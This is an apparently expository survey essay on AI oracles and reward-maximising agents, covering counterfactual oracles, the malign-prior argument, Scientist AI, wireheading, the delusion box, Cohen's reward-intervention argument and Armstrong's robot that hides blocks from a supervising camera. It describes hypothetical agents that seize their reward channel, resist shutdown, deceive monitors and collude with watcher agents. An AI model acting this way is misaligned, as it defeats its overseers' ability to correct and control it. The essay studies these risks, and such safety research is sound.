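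A developer cannot tell from the objective alone whether a predictor will learn to influence events, because "minimise prediction error" can describe both the fitted model and the population of competing versions. Whether it will depends on whether results from after publication affect which model is chosen, as they do when a team picks among saved versions by their live accuracy. An agent that is free to act can also predict well in a cruder way, by replacing its own inputs with something trivial to predict.

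### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to score forecasts without rewarding influence. They assumed the worst, namely an arbitrarily intelligent system that prefers escape to everything else, and at least one possible answer that would persuade people to release it. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. A user asks about something that a machine can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
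2. The oracle produces an answer, and a random device occasionally erases it.
3. If the device erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system keeps a copy, waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.
4. If the device does not erase the answer, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read what it wrote.

The reward is

$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

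where *o* is the answer, *F* is the quantity in question and *S* is the scoring rule. The factor *I*<sub>*E*</sub> is 1 if the device erases the answer and 0 otherwise. An answer that manipulates its readers earns nothing, because the reward is already zero whenever there are readers. The oracle does best by reporting the expected value of *F* in a world where nobody sees the answer. This protection fails if the oracle can tamper with the automatic scorer.

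Suppose the chance of a bank run would be 20% without any forecast. The oracle publishes a forecast of 20%, which reassures readers, and the chance drops to 14.4%. The published forecast is wrong, but the oracle did not choose it for its effect. Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same pattern when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. In their simulation, a published forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a forecast of 6, and the only published forecast that would have come true was 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on the erased forecasts but not on the published ones.

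This kind of error is welcome in a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a person who asks about future dangers wants predictions that prove false because somebody acted on them. The counterfactual oracle describes what will happen if nobody acts on its prediction.

An oracle that is scored only when its answer is erased unread is much less useful for questions about what to try. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if doctors test the treatment even when the answer is erased, because the scorer needs a result. The user must also accept the loss of an erased answer. If he asks a second oracle the same question, the first can anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second answer, which restores the influence the design was meant to remove.

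Erasures also have practical drawbacks. If the device erases one answer in a hundred, a thousand scored answers require about 100,000 questions. Erasing an answer about the next epidemic means letting the outbreak proceed without the warning, and a question about the year 2100 cannot be scored until then. Developers could train on questions that resolve sooner and have lower stakes, but they would then have to trust that the system's accuracy carries over to the important ones.

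Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking what would happen if nobody read the answer. The person asking knows he will read it, so if the outcome depends on what he believes, the answer describes the wrong world. The objection is strongest when the outcome depends mainly on the reader's response, as in a bank run, and hardly matters for a forecast of tomorrow's rainfall.

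Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle. People can read every answer it gives, but it can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. A one-word answer leaves little room for persuasion. The answer can still be self-fulfilling, since a "yes" to "Will this bank fail?" could start a bank run. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend the design for questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone reads it. Splitting a longer answer among several such oracles is also risky, because messages that are safe separately may be dangerous together.

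### Reasoners inside the universal prior

Hiding forecasts from the public does not help if the problem is in the hypotheses that produce them. The essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops an argument, which it credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, about an ideal predictor that uses the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior. The argument needs four premises.

Some short programs generate universes in which intelligent life evolves. The universal prior does not depend on how long a program runs, so a short program that encodes physical laws can have a large weight even if life appears only after an astronomical amount of computation. A program that outputs what happens at a particular place in such a universe counts as a hypothesis about our data.

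The argument also requires that some inhabitants realise that somebody elsewhere may be using a universal prior, and work out which places in their own universe a short program is likely to read from. They must also have a motive to write there. A civilisation that cares about events in other universes might have one, because its messages could affect decisions in a world that relies on the prior. It would write correct predictions of our observations to keep its hypothesis in contention, and a false one when that served its aims.

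The last premise is that the program that runs this civilisation is short enough to compete with the honest program, which contains the laws of our universe and the location of our data. Suppose the honest program takes 1,000 bits, the manipulated one takes 1,010, and both fit all the data so far. The manipulated program then has about 0.1% of their combined weight. If it takes 990 bits instead, it has 99.9%. Supporters of the argument expect the manipulated program to have an advantage, because the honest one must use many bits to pick a single sensor out of a whole universe. The manipulated program doesn't have to specify which data streams matter, because the civilisation can work that out for itself, for example by looking for those on which people base important decisions. But nobody can calculate either program's length, and a difference of twenty bits is enough to reverse the conclusion.

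The program has to contain only the laws from which intelligence evolves, which weakens the objection that general intelligence may not be simple enough to fit in a short program. Critics who doubt that it is point out that AIXI, the best-known formal definition of general intelligence, is not computable, and that human brains are not obviously simple. Their objection is stronger against a prior that also penalises running time, since simulating a universe is about the slowest way to predict the next observation.

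In the discussion *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, one participant said the argument works only if using the prior takes much more computing power than understanding it well enough to control it. Otherwise, the simulated civilisation could not work out what the predictor was going to do. Another participant replied that such gaps are very common, because algorithms for the same problem nearly always differ widely in efficiency. This makes the gap plausible but does not establish it here, where the civilisation would have to predict our data and also find the moments when a lie would benefit it.

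The prior also limits how often manipulation can succeed. The weighted mixture gives our data at least 2<sup>−1000</sup> times the probability that the 1,000-bit honest program gives them. If that program predicts every observation correctly, the mixture's total error cannot exceed 1,000 bits, where the error on each observation is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the mixture gave it. A prediction that gives the true outcome a chance of only 1 in 1,024 adds ten bits, so there can be at most 100 mistakes that bad. This limit is reassuring for weather forecasts but not much help when somebody asks whether a new machine is safe to switch on, since one error may be enough to cause harm.

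No existing predictor uses the universal prior. A neural network performs a limited number of operations for each prediction, far too few to simulate the evolution of a civilisation. The argument is therefore a reason not to treat the universal prior as the ideal that a safe predictor should approximate. To apply it to present systems, we would need a separate reason to think that their training favours hypotheses containing strategic reasoners.

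### Scientist AI

The most developed current proposal for a purely predictive system, the "Scientist AI", aims at an ideal of this kind. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues described it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain and predict the world without having goals in it, and people could use it to help build more capable AI safely, among other things. To reduce the risk that it becomes an agent, they suggested training it on an objective that does not depend on its interactions with the world, or restricting it to counterfactual questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) works out the predictor in much more detail and handles published forecasts differently.

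The system's training data consist of statements that are either true or false. When a website claims that the Earth is flat, the data record only that the website made the claim, with its source and date. The system must separately estimate the probability that the Earth is flat. This is meant to let it learn from human writing without learning to imitate the writers, who have goals and sometimes lie. Bengio and colleagues specify what converting text into such statements must achieve but have no finished algorithm for it.

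The predictor then learns to approximate the posterior

$$P_n(\cdot) = P_0(\cdot \mid D_n)$$

where *P*<sub>0</sub> is the prior and *D*<sub>*n*</sub> is a fixed set of *n* observations. Training must never favour a version of the predictor because of what its published answers cause. That rule also covers the choice among saved versions, which would close the route that Krueger and colleagues demonstrated. Later outcomes may enter a larger dataset for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations. A company might find the rule hard to keep. If it withdraws a version because its public forecasts did badly and releases a rival version instead, it has started selecting predictors by their effects.

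Scientist AI deals with self-fulfilling forecasts by asking about them directly. The predictor estimates the chance of a bank run if the system publishes 20%, if it publishes 50%, and so on. A separate program, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, looks for a number *q* that satisfies

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\tilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)\big)$$

Here *Q* is the predictor's estimate, *y* is the event, *x* is the background information and *Q̃* is the published answer. The "do" means that the predictor treats the published number as set from outside and draws no conclusions from the system's choice of it. In the bank example, this is the condition *f*(*p*) = *p* again, with the same three solutions. The scaffold picks one by a written rule that people can inspect, which may be to choose the answer with the lowest predicted risk of harm. The scaffold would then print 5.9% and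 help to save the bank. This is a deliberate choice about what happens in the world, but the predictor does not make it.

Heitzig prefers to give the oracle no choice between answers, because a capable system might learn to exploit any tie-breaking rule. His oracle answers with a set of probabilities, and he proves that a smallest suitable set always exists. For a simple question, and under mild assumptions about how people react to a range, this set is easy to compute. The calculation starts from the chance of the event if no forecast is published, say 20%. Publishing 20% would lower the chance to 14.4%, publishing 14.4% would lower it to 10%, and the sequence settles at 5.9%. The oracle therefore reports "between 5.9% and 20%", and the true chance after publication falls inside that range.

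If the chance of a run without a forecast were 60%, the same rule would print "between 60% and 94.1%", and publishing that range would make a run more likely. So a rule without discretion can still contribute to the failure of a bank that the scaffold's rule would have saved. Heitzig accepts this kind of influence and objects only to a system that can select it. He also offers a version of the rule that includes every self-fulfilling answer, but for this bank it prints a range from 5.9% to 94.1%, which is almost useless to a depositor.

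Both proposals require knowing how people would react to forecasts that are never published. We can only observe reactions to the published forecast, and Heitzig lists this as an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial cases in which a forecast changes the result and adding them to the training data. Experiments would have to show whether what a system learns from these cases carries over to a financial panic. If the system mispredicts the reaction, a forecast meant to be self-consistent could be false.

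Bengio and colleagues also try to define mathematically what it means for a predictor to have no preference among futures. If two futures are interchangeable under the prior, swapping their labels should swap the forecasts and change nothing else. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step. If the system publishes a probability between 25% and 75% for an upward move, that becomes the true probability. Many different forecasts would therefore be accurate, including ones that steer the number towards 5 by predicting a likely rise below 5 and a likely fall above it. The swapping test excludes these forecasts, because a pull towards 5 would have to come with an equal pull towards −5. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the test allows a pull towards 0, which is unchanged by the swap.

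Their main safety theorem concerns the chance that training accidentally produces a dangerous predictor:

$$\text{chance of a dangerous predictor} \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

*R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective. *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the most that training can multiply such a share. If *R*<sub>shell</sub> is one in a billion and *C*<sub>bad</sub> is a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. The theorem does not supply these numbers. Bengio and colleagues argue that both factors are small, because causing a major disaster would take many false safety judgements that fit together, and nothing in training rewards them.

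The counting argument is open to doubt because it treats a coordinated series of errors as many separate accidents. A system that can predict strategic people must already model how they plan and deceive, so a single fault might cause it to use that knowledge in its own answers and produce the whole series. Bengio and colleagues reply that even an internal planner of this kind would have to produce a rare pattern of errors, which training would find only by accident. No one has yet measured how rare that pattern is in real networks.

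The malign-prior argument presents a different difficulty, because Scientist AI's prior may favour short descriptions, much as the universal prior does. Bengio and colleagues mention that the posterior might explain the data through a hidden strategic actor, but they expect mechanisms capable of sustaining a difficult, harmful course of events to occupy only a small part of the space of models. Christiano's argument can hold even if such mechanisms are rare. It requires only that a few of them have short descriptions, since these would receive most of the weight.

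The theorem cannot settle this, because it uses *P*<sub>*n*</sub> as the standard for both accuracy and harm. If *P*<sub>*n*</sub> gives high weight to a manipulative hypothesis, a predictor that copies it perfectly has made no error by that standard. Bengio and colleagues therefore separately require that *P*<sub>*n*</sub> be safe when deployed with its safeguards, and their analysis excludes deliberately engineered priors and data. The main safeguard is a guardrail that blocks answers whose predicted risk of harm is too high. Those risk predictions come from the same kind of predictor as the answers, so a bias in *P*<sub>*n*</sub> could distort both. Another component, the explainer, provides some independent protection by proposing written statements as reasons for a prediction. If the system's reasons included a hidden actor and it could put them into words, a person might notice.

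## Why a reward maximiser takes control of its reward channel

AIXI chooses its actions solely by the total reward it expects to receive. A pure predictor, such as the one in the Scientist AI proposal, cannot interfere with its own inputs because it takes no actions.

Suppose a person sits beside an AIXI agent and presses a button whenever it has done something useful. Each press sends the agent a reward of 1. The agent receives only this number, not the person's approval. Many programs correctly predict every reward so far. In some of them the reward follows useful work, and in others it follows any press of the button, by anyone. Their predictions differ only for cases where the agent presses the button itself. Once the programs that reward any press have enough weight, a plan to seize the button can score higher than a plan to keep working.

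How much the agent must value future reward for seizing the reward button to be worthwhile depends on how long it has left and what happens if the attempt fails. Suppose it earns an average of 0.5 per cycle through honest work. Seizing the button takes ten cycles, during which it earns nothing, and afterwards it earns 1 per cycle.

| Cycles left | Total from honest work | Chance of success needed if failure means shutdown | Chance needed if the agent can go back to work |
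|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7.5 | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |
| 100 | 50 | 56% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 51% | 1% |

With 15 cycles left, even a certain success would bring in a reward of only 5. With 1,000 left, a one-in-a-hundred chance of success justifies the attempt, as long as the agent loses only time if it fails. Neither the unfinished work nor what happens to the person who used to hold the button affects the calculation unless it changes later rewards.

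Replacing the button with a more elaborate signal does not remove the problem. *Environmental goals*, an entry in Arbital's online reference work on AI alignment, describes an agent whose reward depends on seeing an apricot on a plate. The designers intend the agent to put a real apricot there, but a more capable agent can also produce the same sight in other ways, such as by holding a photograph in front of the camera. Any goal that is a simple function of the agent's inputs has this weakness.

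Taking control of the reward channel is usually called wireheading, which means interfering with the reward or evidence one receives instead of doing what the designers wanted the reward to encourage. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) classes it as one form of reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward. A cleaning robot that tapes over its dirt sensor is wireheading, while one that sweeps dirt under the rug is exploiting a badly chosen measure.

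### Where the argument came from

Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) recounts that Hutter himself, in his 2005 book on AIXI, discussed whether an advanced AI might get more reward by manipulating or threatening the people who provide it. Hutter also considered an agent whose reward serves its survival, with no human to manipulate. He wrote that AIXI might tamper with that reward signal directly but would probably resist doing so, just as most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term consequences.

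The comparison holds only for some plans. If a robot's reward is its battery reading, and it fixes the reading at "full" but lets the battery run down, it soon stops receiving reward. AIXI would reject that plan, but it would also consider fixing the reading and keeping the battery charged, which yields more reward than either neglecting the battery or working without tampering.

Hibbard's 2001 proposal had the same weakness. He suggested that an AI should learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and use it as reward. He later conceded that such an AI might alter people to make them express more happiness.

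Yudkowsky (2005) argued against AIXI in *Technical definitions of FAI*, a message to the SL4 mailing list in January 2005. He imagined somebody proving that a self-improving version of AIXI would always "maximize reward channel". The theorem would still be true but useless if the machine changed what "reward channel" referred to, from a big green button to an internal counter that is easy to increase. He also wrote that if everything worked exactly as Hutter had specified, AIXI would rearrange everything within its reach to keep the reward at its maximum, without regard to human lives. The message states this conclusion without deriving it.

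Yudkowsky later reported that Hutter came to accept this, but the report is disputed. A reader of the 2012 reply to Karnofsky wrote to Hutter, who answered that he had never said it and that these were "mainly open questions". The only supporting witness, Carl Shulman, had actually overheard a similar conversation with another computer scientist, Jürgen Schmidhuber. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he might have misremembered, though he strongly remembered Hutter responding to the worry with a version of AIXI that discounts the future very steeply.

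Hutter's published view changed between 2012 and 2016. In his 2012 survey, he answered "likely no" when considering whether AIXI would hack its reward system, because death would make the long-term reward small, but he referred readers to a paper that argues otherwise. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) wrote that reinforcement learning agents have an incentive to shortcut the reward sensor, and proposed an agent that treats reward as evidence about its goal rather than as the goal itself.

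### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), the paper Hutter referred to, Ring and Orseau place a device between an agent and its world and work out which agents would use it. In a wiki entry on the paper, AlexMennen (2013) credits Yudkowsky with a similar argument in a January 2005 SL4 post. Ring and Orseau's version is far more explicit and also covers agents that receive no reward signal.

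They call the device a delusion box. It stands for any means by which an agent can change its inputs before they reach it. The world behind the box produces an observation, and the box turns it into what the agent receives:

$$o_t = d(a_t,\ o^e_t), \qquad a_t = \langle d_t,\ a^e_t \rangle$$

Here *o*<sup>*e*</sup><sub>*t*</sub> is what the world sends at step *t*, and *o*<sub>*t*</sub> is what the agent receives. Each action *a*<sub>*t*</sub> consists of an ordinary action in the world, *a*<sup>*e*</sup><sub>*t*</sub>, such as moving an arm, and a short program, *d*<sub>*t*</sub>, for the box to run. At the start this program changes nothing, so if the world sends a camera image and a reward of 0.3, the agent receives both unchanged. With the program "replace the reward with 1", the agent receives the same image and a reward of 1.

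The world behind the box cannot read the program, so nobody in this model notices the tampering or punishes it. The agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to be as confident that the box exists as their argument requires. This is a substantial assumption, given Orseau's proof that AIXI explores too little.

They compare four agents that all choose actions by AIXI's method and differ only in what they value and how they weight the future.

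| Agent | What it values | Weight on future steps | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward it receives | Equal, up to a fixed horizon | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that signal success, once only | Halves with each step of delay | Produces the signs of success |
| Prediction-seeking | Each correct guess of its next input | Equal, up to a fixed horizon | Produces inputs that are easy to guess |
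| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | All on one step, a fixed distance ahead | No consistent use |

Statement 1 is that the reward-seeking agent will use the box. Let *P*(DB) be the probability it gives to the existence of a delusion box, and let *r̄* be the average reward it expects without using one. If it programs the box, it can count on at least *P*(DB) × 1, even if the attempt earns nothing in a world without a box. If it leaves the box alone, it earns *r̄* in a world with a box and at most 1 in a world without one. Using the box is certainly better when

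$$P(DB) > P(DB)\,\bar r + \big(1 - P(DB)\big)$$

Collecting the terms in *P*(DB) on the left gives

$$P(DB) > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the threshold is 1/1.5, or two-thirds. If it earns 0.9, the threshold is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. An agent that already does well therefore needs to be more certain before it gives up working.

These figures are the latest point at which the agent switches, because the derivation favours honest work at both steps. Suppose instead that honest work earns 0.5 whether or not the box exists. The agent then gains from relying on the box as soon as *P*(DB) passes 0.5. If it can try the box for a single step and see the result, a much lower probability is enough. With 1,000 steps left, a failed test loses the agent 0.5 in reward, while a successful one adds 0.5 at every step, so a probability of about 0.1% justifies the test.

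Statement 2 covers the goal-seeking agent, which has no reward signal to seize. Its designers have to define the goal in its utility function in terms of observations. Suppose the goal is to see a finished wall, which takes ten steps to build, and the box can produce the right images in three. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so the agent uses the box once *P*(DB) exceeds 2<sup>3−10</sup>, or 1/128. If faking the images took as long as building the wall, the box would offer no advantage.

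Statement 3 matters most for prediction. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each correct guess of its next input and 0 for each wrong one. Under the universal prior, an agent whose true environment has a weight of 2<sup>−1000</sup> can expect to make about a thousand errors before it learns that environment. But it does not need to learn the environment, because all the possible worlds that contain a delusion box have a larger combined weight, perhaps 2<sup>−20</sup>. After about twenty errors, the agent has good evidence that it has a box. It then programs the box to send an endless row of zeros, which it predicts perfectly.

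An agent rewarded only for correct prediction will block its own observations of the world. For example, a weather forecaster of this type with write access to its data feed would do best to replace the readings with a constant, which it could predict perfectly. This result holds only for an agent that chooses actions for their effect on its later accuracy, which a model fitted to fixed records does not do.

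The knowledge-seeking agent behaves differently because it gains by eliminating hypotheses. The box's output comes from the agent's own program, so it contains no information about the world behind the box. An agent that always used the box could never narrow the possibilities beyond "some world with a delusion box". Ring and Orseau therefore argue in Statement 4 that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent will not use the box consistently. Their argument covers a version that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

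They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. That conclusion seems hasty, because few people want an AI whose only objective is to learn, even if it pursues its designers' objective without cheating. It might learn more from watching an epidemic than from stopping it, and it would have a reason to experiment on people if the results were informative.

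Of the three agents that use the box, the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations, so they can no longer see the world. The reward-seeking agent overwrites only its reward and keeps its camera and its ability to reason. Ring and Orseau point out that a human drug user's perception and reasoning are both impaired, which undercuts Hutter's comparison. An agent that can still see and plan can also protect its supply of reward. Ring and Orseau argue that when the world can alter the agent's code, the reward-seeking agent comes to behave like one that values only its own survival.

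Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. The inequality behind Statement 1 is simple and sound. The argument is weaker where it assumes that the agent becomes confident enough about the box, and where it moves from an agent that knows its world to one that has to learn about it.

### No observation separates the message from its meaning

Ring and Orseau start with a goal that is already a function of the agent's inputs. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that even a clever agent cannot work out from observation what its inputs were supposed to indicate. If people send a large reward to indicate that something about the world is satisfactory, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied them, and nothing it could observe would refute this.

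Their example sets aside the difficulty of measuring what people want. A magic instrument infallibly measures how good the world is and displays the result as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the display, and a program reads the number in the image and passes it to the agent as its reward. Michael Cohen explains the argument in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

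The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. In the distal model, the reward equals the number on the display. In the proximal model, it equals the number the camera records. ("Distal" means far from the agent's computation, and "proximal" means close to it.) The two numbers have always been the same, so both models fit the data perfectly.

The agent can test the distal and proximal models with a sheet of paper. Suppose the display reads 0.4, and the agent slides a sheet marked "1" in front of the camera. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.4, the number on the display, while the proximal model predicts 1, the number the camera sees. The agent receives 1, so it discards the distal model. This experiment will always rule out the distal model, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera, whatever its designers intended.

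The interviewers asked whether designers could hold up some sheets of paper during training and tell the agent that those rewards did not count. Cohen replied that the instruction also has to reach the agent as a signal. If the designers press a button to cancel a reward, the proximal model becomes "the number the camera sees, unless somebody has pressed the button", which fits the data just as well. But this model is longer, so a prior that favours short descriptions will give it less weight. He thought it worth investigating whether designers could add enough complications of this kind that the agent would never seriously consider the proximal model.

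### The six assumptions

The conclusion that a sufficiently advanced agent will take control of its reward depends on six assumptions, which Cohen presents as plausible but not certain.

| Assumption | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person | A system with a fixed skill that never has to work out what it should be doing |
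| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | An agent that somebody designs to plan differently, as Cohen has done |
| It does not start out overwhelmingly biased towards the distal model | A chess program |
| It can test the two models cheaply | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| Some course of action open to it would secure control of the reward | An agent with very few possible actions |
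| It will probably beat a weaker opponent in any contest that it can win | An agent no more capable than the people who oppose it |

The second, third and fourth of these work together. Suppose a test loses the agent one unit of reward but, if the proximal model is true, lets it earn an extra 0.5 per cycle afterwards. If the agent gives the proximal model a probability of one in a thousand and has 10,000 cycles left, the expected gain is 5, so the test is worthwhile. The test is not worthwhile with only five cycles left, when the expected gain is 0.0025, or with 10,000 cycles left but a probability of one in a billion, when the expected gain is 0.000005.

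A chess program is in a similar position to the last example. "I get reward when I win" is a short description of its world. The alternative description has to include a planet on which a computer simulates a chess game and sends out a reward, as well as a way to get that reward without winning. If it is thirty bits longer, its prior probability is about a billion times lower. A program whose only actions are chess moves would also struggle to test which description is correct.

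This protection shrinks as the agent takes on broader work. An agent that manages computer systems already needs to model cameras, cables and software, so adding "the reward is what the camera reports" takes only a few more bits. The assumption is therefore more likely to hold for more useful agents.

The fifth assumption differs from the others because it is a claim about how secure the world is against a very capable opponent, which nobody can derive from the theory of reinforcement learning. Cohen argues that a rich enough set of actions probably includes some way of gaining control. One interviewer objected that large and capable groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, and Cohen agreed that it is hard. Those groups were competing against other humans, so their failure is weak evidence about an opponent much more capable than all humans, but it does suggest that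 such an opponent would need a large advantage to succeed.

A separate objection is that trained systems do not aim at reward. The AI researcher Alex Turner made it in an essay titled "Reward is not the optimization target". On this view, training is like breeding the dogs that perform a trick best, since the dogs need never learn that anybody was selecting them. Cohen answered with the example of a system that plays one new video game after another. It has to discover what counts as success in each game, so it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what to do. It can then interfere with whatever it observes. Cohen also doubted that a system could get far more reward than any person without trying to get it.

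The reply works for systems that must learn their goal as they go. It is weaker for a system whose training has covered everything it will ever do, and Cohen allows that such a system might be best described as simply wanting to win at chess. AIXI's rule explicitly maximises reward, so there is no question about what it pursues. For trained systems, experiments have to settle that question, and some small trained systems do wirehead, including both sets of agents in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026).

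### When the agent guards the channel and when it does nothing

An agent may not be harmless even if it only wants to see a "1". It could prop up its sheet of paper and sit still, but people might take the paper away, and they would probably switch the agent off once they realised it had stopped working. An agent that plans far ahead includes these risks in its estimate of future reward.

The same consideration applies to one interviewer's suggestion that the agent would find it easier to break into its own computer and set the reward in memory. That would work until somebody noticed. To keep receiving rewards for a long time, the agent also has to secure the computer, its power supply and anything else that could interrupt the signal.

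The agent would also never stop protecting its reward. Cutting the chance of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million still raises the expected total, and the agent's objective doesn't penalise using energy or effort. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, the researchers' short account in The Conversation, lists asteroids and cosmic rays alongside "meddling humans" as threats to the camera. It concludes that people would compete with the agent for every joule of usable energy on Earth, while the agent tried to use all of that energy on a fortress.

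No hostility to people enters this argument. They matter to the agent because they can interrupt the signal and because they use resources.

The agent does nothing to defend itself when it has little to gain, and how much it gains depends heavily on its discount factor. Suppose an agent already receives a reward of 1 every cycle, expects somebody to switch it off in 60 cycles, and can prevent this by giving up one cycle's reward now. With a discount factor of 0.5, that one reward is half of its total discounted reward, and the rewards after cycle 60 make up less than a billionth of a billionth, so the agent does nothing. With a factor of 0.99, it gives up 1% of the total to protect about 55%, so it defends itself.

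The steeply discounted AIXI that Yudkowsky remembered Hutter proposing relied on this effect. By his account, it would stay in its box and press its button as long as it expected no disturbance in the next five seconds. The design doesn't solve the problem of someone who is already reaching for the switch. An agent that looks only a few seconds ahead is also of little use for planning.

A long-lived agent may also leave its reward channel alone because it is too weak to keep control of it. Cohen expects less advanced systems to avoid obvious tampering, since people would shut them down and end their rewards. An agent in this position earns its reward the way its designers intended. Its good behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do with more power, because an agent that had settled on the distal model would behave the same way.

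Cohen also doesn't think that people can solve this by having moderately advanced agents watch a very advanced one. If the watchers maximise reward too, the most capable agent can offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they have no reason to refuse. One interviewer proposed giving two equally capable agents directly opposed goals. Cohen thought the balance would collapse as soon as either gained a small advantage. He offered no proof, and the outcome would depend on how easily an advantage in one place spreads to others.

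### A robot, six blocks and a camera

*A toy model of the control problem* (Armstrong, 2015) gives a much smaller example, in which an agent without general intelligence defeats its supervision. Armstrong wrote it in response to Jaan Tallinn, who had asked for a model of the control problem that avoided loaded words such as "autonomy" and "consciousness".

A robot moves around a grid, five squares by seven, that contains six blocks and a hole in the bottom right corner. Its designers want it to push one block into the hole and stop. They give it a single reward of 1 if there is a block in the hole at the end, and subtract a tiny amount for each step. But the reward is slightly unreliable, and each block in the hole has only a 0.99 chance of triggering it. With *n* blocks, the chance of getting the reward is

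$$1 - 0.01^{\,n}$$

That comes to 0.99 for one block, 0.9999 for two and 0.999999999999 for six. A robot that maximises its expected reward therefore has a reason to push in all six.

The designers anticipate some misbehaviour and install a simple supervisor, a camera in the bottom left corner that looks along the bottom row to the hole. The supervisor switches the robot off as soon as it detects a block in the hole. The robot's best plan is to block the camera's view with one block, push the other five into the hole, and then push in the block that was hiding them. The camera can then see the hole and the supervisor switches the robot off, but all six blocks are already in.

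In this model the robot leaves its reward signal alone and disables the device that would have stopped it from collecting more. This is a very small-scale example of guarding the channel, and the motive is also very weak. A second block adds almost 0.01 to the expected reward, but the sixth adds only about one ten-billionth, so collecting all six is worthwhile only if the penalty for each step is even smaller. One reader who experimented with a demonstration of this type found that the best strategy under its rules was to do exactly what the humans wanted.

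Armstrong later programmed a simplified version, small enough for a computer to work out the value of every move in every position. *Toy model of the AI control problem* describes how the robot's behaviour changes as the calculation goes deeper, which roughly means looking more moves ahead. At depth 18 the robot still followed a less efficient plan. At depth 20 it blocked the camera and pushed every box into the hole. By depth 45 the table of values was complete, and the robot chose the most efficient plan from any starting position, even if that plan was deceptive. The robot's goal was the same in every run, and the deceptive plan was always the best one available, but the robot found it only with a deeper search.

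In *AI Risk Demos*, Gwern ran the model with a deep Q-network, which learns by trial and error how good each move tends to be and does not plan. It needed perhaps 100,000 trials to learn to block the camera. Anyone watching would have had plenty of time to notice, as a commenter on Armstrong's original post also argued. A program that searches through a model of the grid can find the same plan before it makes a single move, so an observer would get no warning.

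A better world model can have the same effect as a deeper search. In a variant that Gwern discusses, the robot can crush its supervisor in a corner of the grid. If the robot's model does not include what the supervisor does, crushing it brings no benefit, and the robot pushes in a block as quickly as it can. Once the model includes the fact that a working supervisor ends the run, the best plan is to crush the supervisor first. Gwern suggests, using illustrative figures, that a planner might look safe after 1,000 rounds of search and choose the bad plan after 10,000.

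Critics of the model said that the designers could simply have penalised extra blocks, which is true in a world this small. One commenter said that the model's simplicity makes the flaw easy to see but also easy to dismiss. Another thought the problem trivial if the supervisor can calculate in advance everything the robot will do. Armstrong then added the assumption that the robot can model the supervisor too. If each has to simulate the other before it acts, the calculation in general never ends.

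Armstrong also described a version with almost no freedom of action. The robot simply pushes whichever block it is told to push, and a separate program only names the block. That program can still block the camera's view by naming the block in the lower left, waiting until the robot has pushed it into the camera's line of sight, and then naming another. Armstrong calls the program "almost a boxed Oracle". Some commenters objected that the two parts are one agent, a planner with a motor attached. The objection is partly right, because this robot obeys every instruction, whereas the user of a planning oracle can refuse. But each instruction only names a block to push, so a user who checked them one at a time would have to work out what the whole sequence would do before he had a reason to refuse.

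## Objectives designed to remove the incentive to tamper

Designers can penalise the kinds of tampering they know about, but a more capable agent may find others. Several researchers have instead tried to change the objective so that the agent gains nothing from tampering, whatever method it finds.

### Computing utility on a learned model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed building agents that assign utility based on their model of the world and don't value their observations for their own sake. He gives an example from his own house. His dogs are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges from his mental picture of the world that they are reasonably happy. His senses help him keep that picture accurate, but he does not value the sights and sounds themselves, so he would gain nothing by deceiving his own eyes.

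Such an agent first uses its history *h* of actions and observations to find the most probable model of its world:

$$q_0 = \arg\max_{q} \; P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Here *P*(*h* | *q*) is the probability that model *q* gives to the history, and ρ(*q*) is a prior that favours short models. The agent then computes utility inside that model:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\; u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

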